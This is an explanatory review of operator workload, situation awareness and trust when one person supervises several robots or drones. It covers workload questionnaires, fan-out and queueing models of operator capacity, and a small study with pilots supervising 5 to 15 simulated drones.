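# Operator workload in multi-robot supervision and its effects on performance and trust

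## Supervising several robots and measuring load and trust

Multi-robot supervision is the oversight of several robots by a few people, often by one, who set goals, watch progress and step in when a robot cannot manage alone. The robots may be drones, ground vehicles or warehouse machines. Researchers call a large group of robots that coordinate among themselves a swarm. In *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, Wong and Seet (2017) give lower labour costs and fewer people in danger, in places such as a collapsed building, as the two main reasons for using a single supervisor. The drawback is that one person must divide their attention among the robots. Each time the operator switches robots, they must work out again where the next one is and what it is doing. Wong and Seet think this repeated effort, on top of keeping a mental picture of every robot, distinguishes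 the job from supervising one machine.

In one kind of search-and-rescue mission, an operator uses drones to search a park for injured people. The operator marks areas to search on a map, and software proposes which drones should go where. The operator can accept the proposal or assign each drone by hand. The drones send back coarse pictures, and the operator decides whether each one shows a casualty or something else, such as an animal. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) simulated a mission of this kind in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*. As a hypothetical example, one picture a minute might arrive early in a shift and three a minute later on.

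Tripling the stream of pictures changes the task demand, which depends on the situation and not on how the operator feels. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) defines workload as the cost a person incurs to reach a particular level of performance, so a veteran and a novice with the same queue of pictures can have quite different workloads. Performance is the outcome: casualties found, pictures judged correctly, and ground covered. These outcomes can move in opposite directions, since an operator who hurries gets through more pictures but may misjudge more of them.

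Trust is harder to measure. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, define it in the usual way, as an attitude. It is the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and failure would cause harm. Reliance is a behaviour, and it can occur without trust. An operator who accepts every allocation the software proposes is relying on it, perhaps out of trust, or perhaps because watching the pictures leaves no time to check the allocations. Designers want trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's actual reliability, so more trust is not always better.

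### Where the demand comes from

The number of robots is the most obvious source of demand, and the one most researchers have concentrated on. Each added drone gives the operator another position, battery and heading to keep in mind, and may interrupt them. After an interruption, a person can take up to seven seconds to recover and resume the earlier task, according to a figure cited in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of human-swarm research. Yet a larger fleet need not mean proportionally more work. Designers of swarm interfaces often aim to let the operator command the group as a whole without ever dealing with individual machines, which Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) call scale invariance in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. The number of robots one person can handle effectively, called the fan-out, therefore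 depends on the robots and the interface as much as on the person.

Task density can rise while the fleet stays the same size, as it does in the example. If each picture takes 20 seconds to judge, one picture a minute keeps the operator busy for a third of the time, and three a minute leave no time for the drones. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, quote Christopher Wickens's definition of workload as this ratio of time required to time available. The ratio leaves out the kind of attention each task needs. In Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several limited pools of attention, and two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. Studying a picture while watching a map is harder than studying it while listening to a spoken status report, even if the report takes just as long, because the picture and the map both need the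 eyes.

Pace is the speed at which the situation changes. A fire spreads, a casualty moves or a drone drops out, and a plan that was sound two minutes ago no longer fits. Unpredictable events add further demand because the operator cannot prepare for them. Hunt and colleagues highlight abrupt changes in the number of robots, which join or leave a mission through failure and redeployment. Such a change may startle the operator, and the load of a busy spell may linger after it ends. Psychologists call this lingering effect workload history. Because of it, current demand may not be enough to predict current workload.

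In practice, the three sources of workload tend to increase together. Twice as many drones usually send twice as many pictures and can fail twice as often. An experimenter who enlarges the fleet without holding the number of pictures and the failure rate steady cannot tell which of the three tired the operator.

### Too little work

Early workload research came out of aviation and dealt mostly with overload. Later researchers found that underload could harm performance too. The common model is an inverted U, in which performance is best at a middle level of load and declines on either side.

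Operators with too little to do can have two different problems. Their attention can lapse, so that after forty uneventful minutes, for example, they look at a picture of a casualty and fail to notice the casualty. They can also have the out-of-the-loop problem, in which they notice an alarm but have been so little involved in the mission that they must first work out what the drones have been doing. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) attributes this second problem to a lack of engagement in the task, of awareness of its state, and of trust in the system and in fellow operators. Automation that removes routine work can cause it, as can a colleague who takes most of the work.

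The inverted U is only a rough guide to how workload affects performance. Babaei and colleagues point out that people monitor their own load and adjust by trying harder or lowering their goals, so performance can hold steady well outside the middle range of load. They also note that waiting involves some load. In two samples where people did nothing but wait, the average scores on the standard workload questionnaire were 12.0 and 14.8 out of 100.

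### Measuring workload

That questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland developed for aviation. After the task the operator rates six items from 0 to 100 in steps of five: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure the operator also goes through all fifteen pairs of items and picks from each pair the one that mattered more to the load. The number of times an item wins is its weight w, from 0 to 5, and with the ratings r the overall score is

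(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

Many researchers now drop the weights and take the plain average, which performs about as well. The index is now used far beyond cockpits. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed it. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that it was used in nearly a tenth of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction.

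Hart and Staveland argue that only ratings capture what a task was like for the person who did it. They found that people disagree widely about the absolute score of a task but agree fairly well on which tasks are harder. Ratings still have serious weaknesses. A single score given at the end cannot distinguish a steady load from a calm half hour with two frantic minutes. The scale is also not linear, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more load than a score of 60. A worse problem for research on performance and trust is that the six items include self-rated performance and frustration. An operator who believes the mission went badly will tend to report a higher workload for that reason alone, so a correlation between workload and poor performance partly reflects how the score is constructed. In a validation experiment with the index and a rival questionnaire, Babaei and colleagues found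 little evidence that the two agreed or detected the differences that interface designers care about.

The Bedford scale, which also comes from aviation, has the rater answer a short series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether they could complete the task. The answers lead to one of ten grades, which mostly describe how much spare capacity the rater had for other work. This suits supervision well, because spare capacity determines whether an operator can take on another robot. But the grade doesn't show what used up the capacity, and it also depends on the rater's memory.

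Researchers can test spare capacity directly by giving the operator a second task. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, suggest mental arithmetic, reading email or counting birds along the robot's route. If people count more birds with a new interface, and the robot reaches its target just as fast, the new interface demands less attention. The method doesn't require operators to introspect, but the second task adds to the load it is meant to measure, and some people will neglect the robot to count birds. Multiple resource theory also implies that operators may do well at spoken arithmetic even when their visual attention is fully occupied.

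Physiological signals can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) recorded skin conductance, heart rate, heart-rate variability and blink rate alongside NASA-TLX. However, a racing heart may come from fear, physical effort or a hard decision, and pupils respond to the lighting in the room. Different measures of workload also do not reliably agree within one person. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles and measured workload with a rating and a secondary task. For half the participants, situation awareness correlated with only one of the two workload measures, and for another 30 per cent it correlated with neither. A study that uses a single measure can therefore miss a change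 in load that another measure would have detected.

### Measuring situation awareness

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley's widely used account divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them, and anticipating what comes next. In the search mission, the three levels might be knowing where drone 4 is, realising that its low battery will leave the north bank unsearched, and predicting which drone will need help in the next two minutes.

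The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests this by freezing the simulation at unpredictable moments and asking the operator such questions. The experimenter then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, reviewed fourteen systematic reviews and recommend SAGAT as current best practice. Across 64 studies that used it as intended, it detected an expected difference in awareness 94 per cent of the time, though this assumes the expected differences were real. Researchers must first analyse the task in detail to find the right questions, and they cannot use SAGAT during a real rescue because the rescue cannot be paused.

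The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is far easier to use because operators rate their own awareness afterwards. However, operators who missed something do not know that they missed it, so their ratings cannot account for it. Moens and colleagues found that most studies comparing SART with tests like SAGAT reported no significant correlation. SART scores did correlate with NASA-TLX scores, and self-rated awareness correlated with confidence. The outcome of a task also affects the ratings, so operators who succeed by luck can rate their awareness too highly. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) uses both techniques with people who steer a swarm towards a target, including questions about the positions of the robots and the target and about the time left.

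### Measuring trust and reliance

Most trust research depends on questionnaires. The most cited is a twelve-item checklist published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, with some statements about reliability and integrity and others about deception and harm. Kohn and colleagues report that it tends to produce favourable answers and is less sensitive than some alternatives. It also treats distrust as the opposite of trust, which some researchers dispute. Researchers even more often use scales they made up for a single study, frequently one question long, and the results are hard to compare. Operators generally answer questionnaires at the end of a task, although their trust rises and falls during it. With several robots, the answers can also be ambiguous, because an operator may trust the fleet as a whole but be wary of one drone that has failed twice.

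Researchers can instead observe how often operators take over, how often they double-check, and how readily they follow a recommendation. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), participants supervise a robot that fetches goods from shelves while they carry out a separate target-tracking task. For each object, they either let the robot proceed or take control themselves, and each choice shows whether they relied on the robot without their having to answer questions about trust.

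Workload can affect how much people rely on a robot without changing how much they trust it. Kohn and colleagues warn that busy people may rely on automation because they lack the mental resources to do otherwise, and that taking over is easier when they have time. Someone struggling to keep up with the tracking task may therefore leave the robot alone whatever they think of it. If rising workload eroded trust, reliance could still increase, and a researcher who treated reliance as trust would wrongly conclude that trust had grown. Several studies reviewed in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* found that people's stated trust did not match their behaviour. To test the effect of workload on trust, a researcher needs to measure both stated trust and reliance, and keep the two measures separate.

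### The claim, link by link

Rising demand might strain operators, and that strain might worsen their performance and reduce their trust in the robots. Each of these steps may fail to occur. Sharing the job among several people might help with all of these problems. Abioye and colleagues hypothesized that increasing task density would decrease both trust and the combined performance of the human and swarm, which connects demand to trust without the steps in between.

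Greater demand may not raise workload, because the interface may make the extra robots easy to handle or operators may drop less important tasks. This affects how to interpret every later result. If an experimenter triples the number of pictures and operators' workload hardly changes, steady trust ratings don't show how overload would affect trust.

Higher workload may not lower performance. Operators can try harder for a while or settle for a plan that is good enough, and a drowsy operator may even improve with more to do. Causation can also run the other way, since failing at a task makes it feel more demanding.

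The step from workload to trust has the weakest basis in theory. Kohn and colleagues organise their review around a model by Roger Mayer and others, in which trust depends on a person's general readiness to trust and their judgement of the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. Experience of the outcomes then feeds back into that judgement. The model does not include workload, but workload could lower trust indirectly if an overloaded operator loses track of the robots and blames them for the resulting problems. It could also protect trust, because an operator with no time to look will see fewer of the robots' mistakes. Distrust can also increase workload. Olsen and Goodrich observe that users who do not trust a robot intervene much sooner, which leaves them less time for everything else.

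A second operator can share responsibility by monitoring half the images. The two must then keep each other informed, agree on who answers which alarm, and trust each other as well as the drones. If one of them ends up doing nearly everything, the other gradually loses track of what is happening.

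## Models of how many robots one person can handle

A drone that can search alone for a while after each instruction frees its operator to instruct another. Models of operator capacity start from this free time. They treat the operator's attention as the scarce resource and calculate how much of it each robot uses. Designers want such models because finding the best fleet size by experiment is slow and would take many trials with many people at each size considered.

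### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's neglect time, NT, as the time its average performance takes to fall to the lowest level the designer accepts after the operator stops attending to it. In their example, an unattended robot follows a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. On any one leg, its progress drops from full speed to nothing at once, but the average over many legs declines gradually with the time since the operator last attended to it. More trees per hectare shorten the neglect time. Halving the robot's speed lengthens it, because the robot takes longer to reach the next tree, but the robot also gets less done.

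The interaction time, IT, is how long the operator needs to make the robot effective again. If the operator attends to a robot for IT, leaves it for NT and then returns, the robot takes up a fraction IT / (IT + NT) of the operator's time. Dividing the whole of the operator's time by that fraction gives the fan-out:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

If a robot can run unattended for 100 s (its neglect time) and then needs 20 s of the operator's attention (its interaction time), the operator can attend to five other robots while it runs, so the fan-out is 6.

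In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) extend this to mixed fleets. A fleet is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. A robot that can run alone for only 30 s cannot join two others that each need 20 s of the operator's time, however long those two can run alone. The researchers use the term neglect tolerance for NT and IT together, because a robot that runs for an hour but takes an hour to instruct saves the operator little time.

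Crandall and colleagues also show how to measure both numbers with only a few robots. They had 40 students steer simulated robots through mazes and repeatedly interrupted them with arithmetic or a second robot to drive. After 30 s of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40 per cent of its capacity. Robots driven by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had stopped or nearly stopped. A designer who requires high performance must therefore accept a short neglect time and a small fleet, so fan-out depends on the required performance as well as on the robot.

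The same formula can also give a minimum number of robots. In *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023), robot arms do the parts of a job that software can plan, then queue for a person to demonstrate the rest. The fleet size must exceed the ratio of the human's working rate to the software's by at least one, or the person will run out of things to do. This minimum is meant to keep the person fully occupied, which is a poor goal for someone supervising drones over a disaster site.

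### Activity time

Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first placed simulated robots at random in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. The resulting neglect times were much longer than those in actual use. Videotapes showed that people who saw a robot heading for a dead end redirected it before it got there. They also gave robots short, safe goals because they did not trust them to get around obstacles.

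Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, AT, which runs from the operator's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their equation is

fan-out = AT / IT.

Activity time differs from neglect time because a robot can be working while the operator attends to it. An operator who doubts a robot's sense of distance may watch it all the way to its goal, and the robot is then active but not neglected. If O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also working, then

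AT = O × IT + NT, and so fan-out = NT / IT + O.

A car moves nearly all the time its driver is steering it, so O is close to 1, and its neglect time is close to zero. The fan-out is therefore 1, meaning a person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot does nothing during its set-up, so O is 0, but it then runs for days. Olsen and Goodrich's version is the special case where O is 1. In the numerical example, the fan-out is 6 if the robots keep working while the operator instructs them and 5 if they stand still.

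To test the equation, Olsen and Wood held races with cash prizes. Eight people at a time steered up to 18 simulated robots through dark mazes to find ten targets. All the robots had the same controls but differed in intelligence. Some stopped at any obstacle, some bounced off it, and some planned a path around it. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once, which was 1.5, 2.9 and 5.1 for the three types. They then estimated interaction effort by dividing activity time by fan-out. Interaction effort should be constant if it depends only on the controls, and the estimates were 3.1, 2.8 and 2.9, with no statistically significant difference. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the fan-out of the planning robots rose to 9.1, but their interaction effort hardly changed.

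This support is weaker than it looks, because the average number of active robots always equals the rate at which the operator issues commands multiplied by the average time a robot stays active after each one. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the average gap between commands, regardless of the operator's mental processes. The races did show that people issued commands at about the same rate to more and less intelligent robots, so a more intelligent robot increases fan-out roughly in proportion to how long it stays active after each command.

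When Olsen and Wood shrank the display so that people had to scroll, interaction effort rose by 25 per cent or more, and by 46 per cent for the simplest robots. When they made the bouncing robots faster, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 and interaction effort fell from 3.5 to 2.5. They attribute the drop in effort to having fewer active robots to monitor and switch between. If so, interaction time is partly a result of the fleet size it is supposed to predict. Designers still use the fan-out equation for a first estimate. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used it to estimate 10.6 drones before choosing fleet sizes for an experiment.

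### Robots that wait

Both versions of fan-out assume that the operator attends to a robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that this often does not happen. The operator may be dealing with another drone, in which case the robot waits in a queue. Or the operator may not have noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this second kind of waiting to a loss of situation awareness, and it can last from seconds to minutes. They add both to the interaction time as a wait time, WT:

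fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A robot also waits while the operator works out what to do about it, but that delay is counted as part of the interaction time.

They tested the equation with twelve people, mostly officers or trainee officers, each supervising four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. Each participant used one of four versions of a scheduling display. The first was a plain table, and the second showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. In the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each person did one session with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen.

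Waits in the queue averaged 35 s, and waits caused by operators not noticing a problem averaged 264 s. Counting the time operators spent deciding what to do as waiting, unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits from the harder session in the equation, the estimated capacity fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the display. Even for people whose drones fired by themselves, it fell by 36 per cent, because they still failed to notice when a plan needed changing. The group with warnings and suggestions struggled most. They became absorbed in tidying up the schedule and lost track of the drones, and by the revised estimate they couldn't effectively control even the four they had. But each display had only three users, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain.

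The equation also double-counts some of the operator's time. A second drone queues while the operator helps the first, so adding queueing time to interaction time counts the same period twice. Waits that the operator didn't notice don't have this problem, because Cummings and Mitchell counted them only when the operator was doing nothing else. Queueing made up only about an eighth of the wait time they added, and most of the fall in capacity would remain if queueing time were left out.

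### The robots as a queue

Queueing theory can handle the waits without counting them twice. The standard model is the machine-repair problem, in which a fixed number of machines share one repairer. Suppose each robot runs for an average of 100 s before stopping, and the operator deals with stopped robots one at a time, taking an average of 20 s for each. Suppose both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common, long ones are occasional, and how long a robot has already run doesn't help predict when it will stop. The model is called "finite-source" because a stopped robot cannot stop again, so calls for help arrive more slowly as the queue grows.

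Let N be the number of robots and P(n) the share of time during which exactly n of them are stopped, counting the one the operator is attending to. In the long run, the fleet must go from n − 1 stopped robots to n as often as it goes back. When n − 1 robots are stopped, N − n + 1 are running, and each stops on average once in 100 s. The operator puts a robot right on average once in 20 s. Balancing the two flows gives

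P(n) = 0.2 × (N − n + 1) × P(n − 1).

For three robots, setting P(0) provisionally to 1 gives relative weights of 1, 0.6, 0.24 and 0.048 for zero, one, two and three stopped robots, which add up to 1.888. The operator is idle only when no robot is stopped, which is 1 / 1.888, or 53 per cent of the time, and busy for the other 47 per cent. Since each job takes 20 s, the operator completes one about every 42.5 s. Each job allows a robot to work for 100 s, so 100 / 42.5, or about 2.4, robots are working on average. Each robot gets a turn every 3 × 42.5 = 127.5 s. Of that time, it works for 100 s, has the operator's attention for 20 s and waits for about 8 s.

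The same steps for larger fleets give these results:

| Robots in the fleet | Operator busy | Mean wait per call | Robots working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 8 s | 2.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 28 s | 4.0 |
| 9 | 96% | 67 s | 4.8 |

With three robots, an average of 2.4 are working at any moment. Adding three more raises that average by 1.7, and another three raise it by only 0.8. The average cannot exceed five for a fleet of any size, because the operator can restart at most one robot every 20 s and each runs for 100 s before it needs restarting. With nine robots, about three are waiting for the operator at any moment.

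Simple fan-out gave 6 for the same robots, but that assumes they stop at perfectly even intervals, so that five are always working while the operator attends to the sixth. If they stop at random times, only four are working on average, yet the operator is idle 19 per cent of the time, because all six are sometimes running and three sometimes stop together. Average demand does not show this clustering. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) describes robots that practise handling small objects and occasionally need a person to step in. It estimates that ten of them would keep one operator busy only 9 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

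How many robots the operator in the example can handle depends on the consequences of a wait. A 67 s wait only delays a ground robot that is standing still, but a drone drifting towards a power line may be lost in that time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The example's operator would be busy 60 per cent of the time with four robots and 72 per cent with five, so a designer applying that threshold would stop at four. The chapter *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* adds the cost of the mission to the model, which is a more direct way to determine how many robots an operator can handle.

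The queue also shows that the capacity given by the equation with wait times depends on the size of the fleet in which the designer measured the wait. With the mean waits from the table, the equation gives a capacity of 4.6 robots if the wait was measured in a fleet of three, 3.1 if in a fleet of six, and 2.1 if in a fleet of nine, even though the robots and the operator are identical in all three cases.

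### Variable jobs and the order of service

The time a person takes varies from job to job and is not always 20 s. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compared a person and a robot doing the same factory work and found that the person's times varied more, with occasional long delays from interruptions, errors and fatigue that a mean would hide. Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2020) add that people get faster with practice, so a schedule based on their first hour may not suit them by the tenth.

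When jobs vary in length, the order in which the operator does them affects the robots' total downtime. Mau and Dolan (2006), in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, illustrate this with two robots that stop at the same moment, one needing 10 units of the operator's time and the other 5. If the operator does the long job first, the robots are down for 10 and 15 units, a total of 25. Doing the short job first reduces the total to 20, with one robot down for 5 units and the other for 15.

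The choice is harder if the short job arrives while the operator is already busy. Say the operator has spent a time d on a job of length a when a job of length b comes in, and that an abandoned job has to start again from the beginning. If the operator carries on, the robots' total downtime is 2a − d + b. Switching makes it 2b + d + a. Switching is therefore better only if

b + 2d < a.

With a = 10, b = 7 and d = 2, the left side is 11, so the operator should carry on. Mau and Dolan based a scheduling rule on this comparison. The rule takes short jobs first but gives extra weight to how long ago each job arrived. In simulations of large fleets, it cut downtime by about 30 per cent compared with answering robots in the order they called when jobs averaged 15 units and varied little, and by up to 54 per cent when short, medium and long jobs were mixed.

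They also counted how many of 25 robots the operator could handle in one neglect time of 180 units. When the jobs averaged 5, 25 or 45 units, dividing the neglect time by the mean interaction time gave 7.2 robots. The operator handled 6.6 robots when answering them in order of arrival and 11.1 when following the new rule. With jobs of 5, 85 or 165 units, the operator handled 1.8 in order of arrival and 6.5 with the new rule.

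From such simulations, Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concludes that fan-out is a lower bound on the size of a practical team. Cummings and Mitchell treat the same equation as an upper bound that is too high. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the operator. Mau and Dolan's simulated operator never overlooks a robot, always follows the recommended order and knows in advance how long each job will take. Counting the robots dealt with in a fixed time also favours easy jobs, and Mau and Dolan acknowledge that a robot with a long job may wait a very long time. That job may be urgent. For human supervisors, who do overlook robots, Cummings and Mitchell's interpretation is safer.

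The gains also depend on good forecasts of how long each job will take. In the queueing example, if the operator cannot tell long jobs from short ones, answering in a different order changes which robot waits but not the average wait. A scheduler needs robots that can diagnose their own problems well enough to estimate how long a repair will take.

Robots that can diagnose their own problems could also ask the operator for help less often. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) uses a queue that a robot may decline to join ("balking" in queueing theory). Before calling the operator, the robot compares the likely loss from waiting with the loss from trying to recover alone and failing. This shortens the queue, but the operator learns about some problems only after the robot has made them worse.

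### Overload from moment to moment

All these models describe averages over a mission. An operator with five drones may be comfortable for ten minutes and overwhelmed in the eleventh, and a fan-out of five doesn't indicate when that will happen. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) instead uses the components of fan-out to predict whether the operator is about to miss a particular threat.

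*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) describes how the model works in a simulation with five drones and eighteen hazard areas, one of which moves every four seconds. A drone that flies through a hazard suffers damage unless the operator reroutes it. In place of neglect time, the model uses the time left until the drone reaches the hazard, measured when its path first crosses it. The other two inputs come from an eye tracker. The time the operator took to look at the objects involved stands in for the wait caused by poor attention, and the number of times the operator's gaze settled on irrelevant objects stands in for the wait in the queue. Every half second the software combines these inputs into a probability that the drone will suffer damage, and the hazard flashes if that probability passes a threshold.

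In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, the model also worked on variants of the task it was built for, and warnings based on it halved the rate of damage compared with no warnings. So the moment-by-moment version of fan-out can help predict when operators will fail. However, the model defines overload narrowly. It counts operators as overloaded if a drone is about to be damaged and they are not going to prevent it, whether they are too busy or not paying attention. The method also requires an eye tracker and a task in which software can detect the danger in advance. The second requirement is hard to meet in a search for casualties, where the operator is needed partly because software can't tell which pictures matter.

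### How the assumptions hold up

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compares the formulas most directly. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze that blew up after eight minutes. The best fleet size, judged by objects collected and robots lost, was between four and six. The experimenters then checked whether the formulas would have predicted that best size, using measurements from each fleet size in turn.

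None of the methods consistently predicted how many robots one person could handle. NT / IT + 1 gave a reasonable answer from the fleets of six and eight but too low a figure from the smaller ones. Counting the robots active at once also gave too low a figure from the smaller fleets. The version with wait times gave nearly the same answer from every fleet, but it was too low. A method that also used the robots' performance while neglected predicted three robots from most fleets and five from one. A designer with only two prototypes to test would have got a misleading answer from every method.

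The main problem was neglect time, which the formulas treat as a fixed property of the robot and its surroundings, but which rose sharply with fleet size. People with two robots had time to spare and kept correcting the robots' routes, which cut the neglect periods short. People with eight left them alone until they reached their goals, and also sent them deeper into the maze. Interaction time differed by only about two seconds between two robots and eight. The version with wait times was so consistent because the longer waits in large fleets offset the longer neglect times.

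Models also commonly assume that the robots are independent, so that a problem with one doesn't affect the others. Crandall and colleagues tested their 2005 predictions on people who managed three robots, any of which could collect any goal. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had stationed the robots in different regions, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest. The model did not account for operators deliberately leaving a robot idle. Dependence can also lengthen waits. If a gust of wind stops all six drones in the queueing example at once, the last one waits about 100 s, more than three times the usual average.

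The queueing example also assumes that the operator works at the same speed however busy they are. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) uses a model in which people perceive and respond fastest when their recent utilisation is at an intermediate level, so it schedules rest between tasks to keep the operator near that level. On this view, the operator's 19 per cent idle time in the six-robot fleet may help their performance. According to research reviewed in *Effects of Workload Transitions* (2020), changes in workload can also impair performance, an effect that a long-run average cannot capture.

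Switching between robots also takes time. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton found that people doing a computer task took 3.8 s to resume after an interruption, compared with 1.9 s between uninterrupted actions. The pause may be longer with drones, since the operator has to recall each one's situation. Crandall and colleagues' measurements include some of this switching time, because their participants always came back to the robot from another task. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate it from the rest of the interaction, because cursor movements show which drone a person has selected but not when they have understood its situation. A designer who times uninterrupted interactions with a single robot will miss it. The operator in the six-robot example is already busy most of the time, so adding even 5 s of switching time to each interaction has a large effect. Simple fan-out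 falls from 6 to 5, the mean wait rises from 28 to 45 s, and the number of robots working falls from 4.0 to 3.5.

None of these models predicts trust, so they can't be used to calculate how much long queues or a busy operator would lower it. Trust can, however, affect their inputs. For example, a wary operator who checks each robot after 50 s instead of 100 s has a simple fan-out of 3.5 instead of 6. Longer neglect times are not in themselves a sign of growing trust. Crandall and Cummings's participants left their robots alone for longer in large fleets, but they also had more to do and their robots had further to travel.

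## Experiments that vary the number of robots

None of the formulas reliably predicted how many robots one person can handle, so researchers still have to test people with fleets of different sizes. In 2026, *FleetScape* tested its mixed-reality display by having experienced pilots use it to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones.

### Six pilots and up to fifteen drones

Each pilot wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of a city district, with a flat map, a list of each drone's status, and the camera picture from the selected drone beside it. The drones inspected five buildings at 532 waypoints on 18 surfaces. The drones chose surfaces, planned routes and avoided one another without help. The pilot relaunched drones after charging and could send a drone to a different surface. When a drone lost its satellite position or came close to a collision, the pilot had to fly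 it by hand.

Five of the six pilots held a licence, and the sixth had flown drones for photography for eight years. Each flew three seven-minute missions, one with each fleet size, in varying orders. The experimenters paused every mission three times, hid the display and asked SAGAT questions. Some were about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next, and the rest were about how many drones had stopped, why, and how many would probably stop within a minute. After each mission the pilots rated their workload on the ten-grade Bedford scale and their own awareness on a short version of SART.

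| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Workload (Bedford) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Waypoints covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Waypoints covered in total, of 532 | 198 | 382 | 482 |

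Awareness of drone status fell by about a quarter between five and ten drones and barely changed beyond ten. The designers conclude that pilots reached the limit of their capacity to monitor individual drones somewhere between those two numbers. Awareness of the mission held up better on average. Within that average, pilots got better at naming the buildings where drones were working (from 0.65 to 0.80) but worse at counting the buildings with finished surfaces (from 0.85 to 0.58).

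The designers credit the improvement to the coloured dots that marked scanned surfaces on the miniature. The question may also have become easier, because with fifteen drones spread over five buildings, a pilot who answers "all of them" will often be right. The questions about drone status probably became harder, because a larger fleet has more stopped drones to account for. Some of the measured change in awareness may therefore come from changes in how hard the questions were.

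Self-rated awareness kept falling between ten and fifteen drones, although scores on the awareness tests had levelled off. The short SART subtracts a rating of how much attention the task demanded, so a busier pilot scores lower even with an equally good grasp of the situation.

Workload rose by 1.7 grades and then by 0.5, but the pilots' ratings had a standard deviation of just over 2 grades at every fleet size. With six pilots, the second increase could easily be due to chance. The designers call the study exploratory and report no significance tests.

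The total number of waypoints covered kept rising, but by less each time. The second five drones added 184 waypoints and the third five added about 100. Overstretched pilots may explain some of this, but the drones were also running out of waypoints to cover. The site had only 532, so fifteen drones could have averaged at most 35.5 each, compared with the 38.2 averaged by the fleet of ten. The size of the site therefore accounts for at least 2.7 of the 6.1 waypoints lost per drone. The rest of the drop is hard to interpret because drones have to fly further between jobs when few unfinished surfaces remain.

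The number of emergencies also grew with the fleet. At the designers' estimated rate of 0.4 satellite failures per drone per mission, a pilot faced about two failures with five drones and about six with fifteen. Emergencies also increase with fleet size in real fleets, so the results are useful for choosing a fleet size, but they don't separate the effort of keeping track of more drones from the effort of rescuing more of them.

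### From planning to handling exceptions

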